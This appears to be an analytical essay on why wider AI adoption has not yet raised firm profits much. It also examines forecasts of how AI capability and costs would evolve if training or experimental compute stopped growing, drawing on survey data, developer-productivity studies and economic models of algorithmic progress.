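Wider use has not yet raised profits at most firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share rolling out AI agents beyond pilot projects rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

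The profits behind that share could have grown without changing it, but there is little sign that they did. About 6 per cent of respondents, the same as a year earlier, credited AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and described its value as significant. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but only 14 per cent reported in 2026 that it had.

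Individual workers were more positive, and 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive. People don't always judge their own productivity well, and most can't measure how AI affects their employer's profit. Competition may also lead employers to cut prices, so that some of the benefit goes to customers instead of profit. Profit is therefore an imperfect measure of output, but a large increase in output would probably have shown up somewhere in these answers.

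In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 6 per cent most successful with AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey, which sells advice on reorganising companies, presents this as a lesson for other firms. It may be right, but the successful group contains only 92 respondents, and a firm that already profits from AI has more reason to reorganise around it.

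### A company that doubled its code changes

Programming offers better evidence because computers record the work. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company set a goal of doubling each engineer's output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

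The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The pull requests also became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate, in logarithms, is

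0.11 + 0.27 = 0.38, and e^0.38 ≈ 1.46

The 0.11 is an immediate jump of about 12 per cent in a developer's output when they start using AI, and the 0.27 is a further gain that builds up with use. By this estimate, AI had raised a developer's output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

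The gain that builds up with use would matter most if models stopped improving. If it comes from practice, developers could keep getting more out of an unchanged model for months or years. But the company's use of AI was rising steeply during the study, just as Anthropic released three new models, and the records don't show which model anyone used. When the researchers tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no release, they found one as large as those after the releases. The data therefore can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, and practice could account for most of the gain or very little of it.

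The extra output came with higher spending on the main AI tool, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is still cheap compared with a programmer's time.

The reviewers had a harder problem because the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The company dealt with this mostly by using AI for reviews as well.

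| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. That measure would miss slower damage, such as a growing amount of code that nobody at the company understands.

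Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The weaker result for older projects fits a randomised study by METR, cited by The National, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on software they knew well when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

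### From written code to released software

A pull request is only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at every stage up to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

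| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180 per cent increase in commits led to only 30 per cent more releases. More new apps have appeared in the main app stores since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The additional apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them.

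These figures leave out software that companies write for themselves, which doesn't appear in app stores but could account for much of the benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI.

The gains shrink on the way to release because writing code is only one stage of the work. People still decide what to build, review the changes and test the product. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of AI output and human effort, and estimate that one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two have equal weight, which is a simplification, their estimate gives

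Y = (½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent checking and releasing it, and Y is finished output. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises finished output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both code and human effort doubles finished output.

On this account, a firm that already has plenty of AI-written code gains little from a model that writes more, and gains more from speeding up the later stages. A better model might help by writing code that needs less review, but the firm could also use an existing model in those stages, as the company in He's study did. This is one of the better reasons to expect output to keep rising for some time after a freeze.

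Outside programming, much of the delay comes before the model does any work. A model can't answer a question about a customer's contract until the firm gives it access to the contract, and firms often keep such records in several old systems with different rules about who may see them. Somebody then has to connect the model to those systems and maintain the connection. Cost is a smaller obstacle, though about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation limited its use of AI because of running costs.

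Liability also slows adoption. An accountant who signs accounts is responsible for any mistakes in them, even if an AI prepared them, so the accountant has good reason to check the AI's work. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the firm saves little. The same concern may help explain the slow adoption of AI in radiology. A more reliable model would need less checking, but courts, insurers and professional bodies would still have to decide how much checking is enough.

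### The comparison with electric factories

AI could take decades to spread because firms need products built around the models, trained staff and new procedures, and governments have to settle the rules. The speed of these changes depends on institutions, however fast the models improve. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy.

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of such a delay in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. He compared computers with electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. When owners switched to electricity, many replaced only the engine at first and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little.

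The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power in 1899, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the rest of the factory as it was. This makes the flat profits in McKinsey's survey less surprising, because firms may have bought the tool without yet redesigning the work.

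The electrification of factories is a weaker guide to how long the change will take. A factory owner often had to wait for a building to wear out before replacing it made sense, whereas an office can subscribe to a model in an afternoon. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records. The software company in He's study took ten months to double its output of pull requests, compared with forty years for electrification, although the company had unusually favourable conditions.

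In other respects, AI may be harder to adopt than electricity. A motor does the same thing every time, so an owner could design a factory around it without employing someone to check its work. Electrical equipment also improved and power became cheaper during those forty years. Electrification is evidence that a new technology can take a long time to produce benefits, but it doesn't show what would happen if the technology stopped improving at the start.

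### Why better models would still help

People who use a model every day often say that it is all they need. *The Three AI Pills* describes a user who told Sam Altman this about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Altman publicly disagreed. thezvi agrees with Altman. Altman has a newer model to sell, but users may well be bad at imagining what a better model would let them do.

The programming data support him. Developers using only autocomplete, the kind of tool GitHub launched in 2022, produced 36 per cent more commits and 10 per cent more releases. If AI tools had not advanced beyond autocomplete, developers would probably have missed about two-thirds of the gain in releases they achieved by 2026, unless long practice had made up the difference.

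Some of that later improvement came from better programs around the models. Thompson has argued that Claude Opus 4.5 seemed so useful in late 2025 because of changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, rather than the model itself. But an agent built around the models of 2022 would have been much weaker, so better programs can't explain all of the improvement.

Unreliability limits how much work a firm can hand over. Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong at every moment of a task. If its 50 per cent time horizon is h hours, its chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person t hours is

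p = 0.5^(t/h)

With a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about five hours. For a 99 per cent success rate, it would have to be limited to tasks of about 14 minutes. Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly, but high reliability still requires much shorter tasks. A firm can give an unreliable model long tasks if someone can check the result quickly, as a programmer can when good tests exist. Otherwise, an employee has to supervise the work in short pieces, which removes much of the saving.

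### How a frozen model ages

A frozen model also goes out of date. Its training data ends on a certain date, but tax rules change, companies merge, and programmers release new versions of the software it writes code for. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches current documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. This works well for a single fact, such as this year's tax rate.

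Retrieval is less useful when a change affects many things at once. A model trained on millions of examples of an old programming library (a collection of ready-made code) may keep using the old commands even with the new manual in its prompt. The search can also miss changes the user doesn't ask about. If a question about dismissing an employee doesn't mention a new law, the search may not find it, and the model will give a confident answer based on the old one. The prompt also has to include more corrections as the years pass, so each use of the model takes more inference compute.

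Fine-tuning on recent documents could correct more of these errors at modest cost, much as weather agencies retrain their networks when the input data change. Developers could also train a new model of the same size on newer data, using about as much compute as before. They could still do both if training compute stopped growing. Firms in 2031 would be left relying on what the models of 2026 had learned only if nearly all training were banned.

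## What forecasts imply if training compute stops growing

Retraining a model of the same size on newer data would keep it up to date but might not make it much more capable. A few researchers have tried to calculate how general capability depends on compute, mostly using METR's time horizon. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It has probably doubled faster than that for recent models, because growth sped up in 2024.

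### Equations that tie progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use two equations. The first is

Y = F(A · C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much useful training a developer gets from each operation. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how researchers improve A:

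dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that F is a power law, so that Y is proportional to (A · C)^γ. The growth rates are then related by

growth of Y = γ · (growth of A + growth of C)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that

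growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Everything before the last term is a constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

The power law follows from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025, when its compute and its models' horizons both grew at steady rates. But the number of researchers and much else grew too, so the record doesn't establish that compute was the cause. Whitfill and colleagues also ran the second equation with human researchers added. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

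They also tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for the balance between model size and training data raised this to 95 per cent. The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.

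This test supports the power law but isn't conclusive, because the line flattens slightly at the top and most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, a model would complete half of all one-month tasks in 2029, but with the slowdown this would happen in 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years, because models reach that level later and more of the wait falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer still, and one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

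### Freezing training runs or freezing all research

These forecasts assume that compute keeps growing, only more slowly. If growth stopped, the result would depend on which kind of compute stopped growing. A legal limit on training runs would freeze training compute (C) but could still let laboratories run more and more small experiments. A shortage of chips or electricity would freeze experiment compute (E) as well.

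Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, if only C stopped growing, the horizon would grow at about 49 per cent (0.95/1.95) of its former rate, so a doubling that used to take seven months would take about 14.

If E stopped too, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. As an illustration, take β = 1 and suppose that efficiency is growing 3.5-fold a year when the stop begins, which is the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. With β = 1, the exponent on A in the second equation is zero, so efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. Since the natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, after t years

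A = A₀ · (1 + 1.25t)

After five years, efficiency is about 7 times its starting level, compared with about 525 times (3.5⁵) on the old trend. The table applies these figures to a model that has a 16-hour horizon when compute stops growing. The first row uses the seven-month doubling time, and the other two use the slope of 0.45.

| Five years later | Algorithmic efficiency | Time horizon | In working time |
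|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stops | 525 times | 380 times | about three years |
| Training compute frozen | 525 times | 17 times | about seven weeks |
| Training and experimental compute frozen | 7 times | 2.5 times | about one week |

In the last row, progress slows sharply but continues. The model takes five years to go from two-day tasks to one-week tasks, which would have taken about nine months on the old trend.

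Other plausible inputs give similar results. With β at 0.5, efficiency rises 17-fold in five years and the horizon 3.6-fold. With β at 2, efficiency rises 3.7-fold and the horizon 1.8-fold. The starting rate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 37 times a year, but with β = 1 the five-year gain in efficiency varies only from 4-fold to 19-fold across that range.

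A freeze on spending would be milder than a freeze on compute, because chips keep improving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates long-run growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, so a fixed budget would buy about 7.6 times as much compute after five years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) argues more generally that once the yearly budget of resources is fixed, the speed of further progress depends on how fast hardware, algorithms and systems become more efficient.

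### Algorithms that need scale

The worked example uses one figure for algorithmic efficiency, whatever the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that algorithmic efficiency depends heavily on the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

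One study removed individual improvements from a small Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Together, the improvements it tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older design. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes the study could not test raised the total to about 76 times.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 levels of compute gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic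 scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the two changes that matter more at larger sizes, the switch to the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grew. That source of improvement would end when compute stopped growing, so the worked example may be too optimistic. However, their largest figures are long extrapolations from networks with at most 29 million parameters. They also ran no experiments on data and did not study methods introduced after 2023, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning.

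A new design discovered during a freeze would still be valuable, because developers could use it at the size they had already reached. Recognising it would be harder than using it, because an idea that helps only in large runs may look useless in small experiments, and laboratories could not keep increasing the size of their tests.

Progress appears faster when measured at a fixed level of performance. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain the fall, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Gains that appear only in larger runs can explain little of it, because the target is fixed. Better data may explain some of it.

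Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency in general improves three- to sixfold a year. Some of these estimates come from periods when models were also growing, so they may include the effect that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The GPT-2 figure is a better guide to progress under a freeze, though it also comes from years when researchers' compute for experiments was growing.

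### Whether AI researchers could replace extra compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. This assumption rules out a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and keep improving software on the same hardware.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this could happen. Once AI can do all the work of human AI researchers, better software will let the same chips run more of these AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they will improve the software further. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling of performance also doubles the AI workforce, the time it takes compared with the previous doubling is

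2^(1/r) / 2

The time each doubling takes, relative to the one before, is the factor by which the required effort grows divided by the factor by which the workforce grows. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows.

Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's central estimate that r is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out some sources of improvement, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, so Eth and Davidson put r for AI software as a whole at roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give roughly even odds that such a feedback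 loop would accelerate progress.

All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more compute every year. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware might lower r significantly, but they give several reasons why the effect could be smaller. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for each run, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could design experiments better, stop bad ones early and concentrate on scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need little compute.

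These replies are reasonable for improvements that work at any size, but less convincing for ideas whose value appears only in large runs. Eth and Davidson also recognise that useful experiments may need to get larger as models become more capable, which would use up some of the savings.

The version of Whitfill's equations that includes researchers gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In that version, labour accounts for about 67 per cent of OpenAI's research input and compute for the rest. If AI did all the labour, the AI workforce grew in line with algorithmic efficiency, and compute stayed fixed, the equivalent of r would be 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, so progress would fade. If labour were the only input, r would be 0.95, almost enough to keep progress steady. This calculation counts only the number of AI researchers, so it would understate the effect if they also became much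 more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI could keep accelerating AI progress if training compute and human labour were held fixed. They estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9 per cent. Over 16 points, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, gains of 9 per cent a point would make researchers four times as productive, but continued acceleration would require them to be about nine times as productive.

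Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Naam (2026) also draws on their model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* but concludes that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to cross it. The difference between the two estimates shows that the inputs are poorly known.

In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who did most of the work on the slowdown forecast, write that the evidence for limits on compute, data or experiments is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The slowdown forecast applies only if no such acceleration happens.

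The effect of a freeze would depend heavily on when it began. If it began after AI could do most AI research, progress on existing hardware might continue quickly. An earlier freeze would also delay models good enough to do that research. Current estimates suggest that AI doesn't yet speed up AI research enough to make up for a complete freeze, so one that began now would probably slow progress. A limit on training runs alone would be less likely to slow it, because laboratories could keep giving their AI researchers more compute for experiments.

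### Slow progress in the International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The report treats all four as plausible. AI progress accelerates in one, continues at its recent pace in another, and slows or stalls in the other two.

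If progress slows, AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants that know a great deal, reason well in standard ways, use computers and remember relevant information, but don't reliably learn new skills. Compute still grows in this scenario, but more slowly because hardware, energy and data are in short supply and investors see lower returns. The historical comparison is antibiotics, which chemists discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and much more slowly once they had found the easy ones.

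If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do many tasks that take people hours, but they make things up and need people to guide and check them. Limited access to compute or a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs could cause such a stall. The use of AI could keep growing after its abilities stopped improving, just as flying became far more common after the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960.

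The worked example with both kinds of compute frozen falls between these two scenarios, since compute stops growing but algorithms still improve. Both scenarios may start from too low a level, because some forecasts in the same report are already out of date. Experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would solve 75 per cent of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has already solved nearly all the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier.

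### Catching up after a stop

A freeze might only postpone progress. *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts essay from the GPT-4 period, describes two extremes. After a pause, developers might quickly return to where they would have been without it, or they might resume at the old rate and remain behind by the length of the pause. The essay expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between. It uses "overhang" to mean the training compute that laboratories could quickly add, not unused abilities.

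In Whitfill's equations, how far progress recovers after a freeze depends largely on whether the supply of chips kept growing during it. If experimental compute jumps to the level it would have reached without the freeze as soon as the five-year freeze in the worked example ends, algorithmic efficiency reaches half of its old trend level in about six and a half months and 92 per cent in two years. If compute instead starts growing again from its frozen level, progress stays almost five years behind the old trend.

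Such a rapid recovery is probably unrealistic, because the equations place no limit on how many experiments can run at once and leave out what developers learn from one training run to the next. AI Impacts argues that a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if the laboratory had already completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run. An industry whose training compute had stopped growing would also have missed years of the revenue, investment, recruits and user data that better models attract.

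Rapid catch-up also requires the restriction to end suddenly. A limit might expire on a set date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it for fear that a rival country was getting ahead. Raising the limit in steps would slow the recovery. Anthropic's current delay is short enough that the company could probably make up most of the lost time.

### What the forecasts leave out

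These calculations measure progress by the time horizon or the Epoch index, so they miss most gains from models trained on new data from a single field, such as weather records or hospital scans.

The forecasts only partly account for scaffolds. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress includes improvements made after pretraining, but their equations have no term for inference compute. They therefore omit any modest gain in time horizon a developer could get from a frozen model by using more inference compute on each task.

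The forecasts also leave out how widely people use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems that match people in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and staff training. Hospitals could keep adopting these systems even if training compute stopped growing.

Lower prices would help too. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment in compute stopped growing. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But that rate depends on algorithms for running models continuing to become about three times as efficient every year, which might not happen if compute for experiments stopped growing. If only hardware improved, lowering the cost 1.5-fold a year, the same work would still cost about $88 million after six years.
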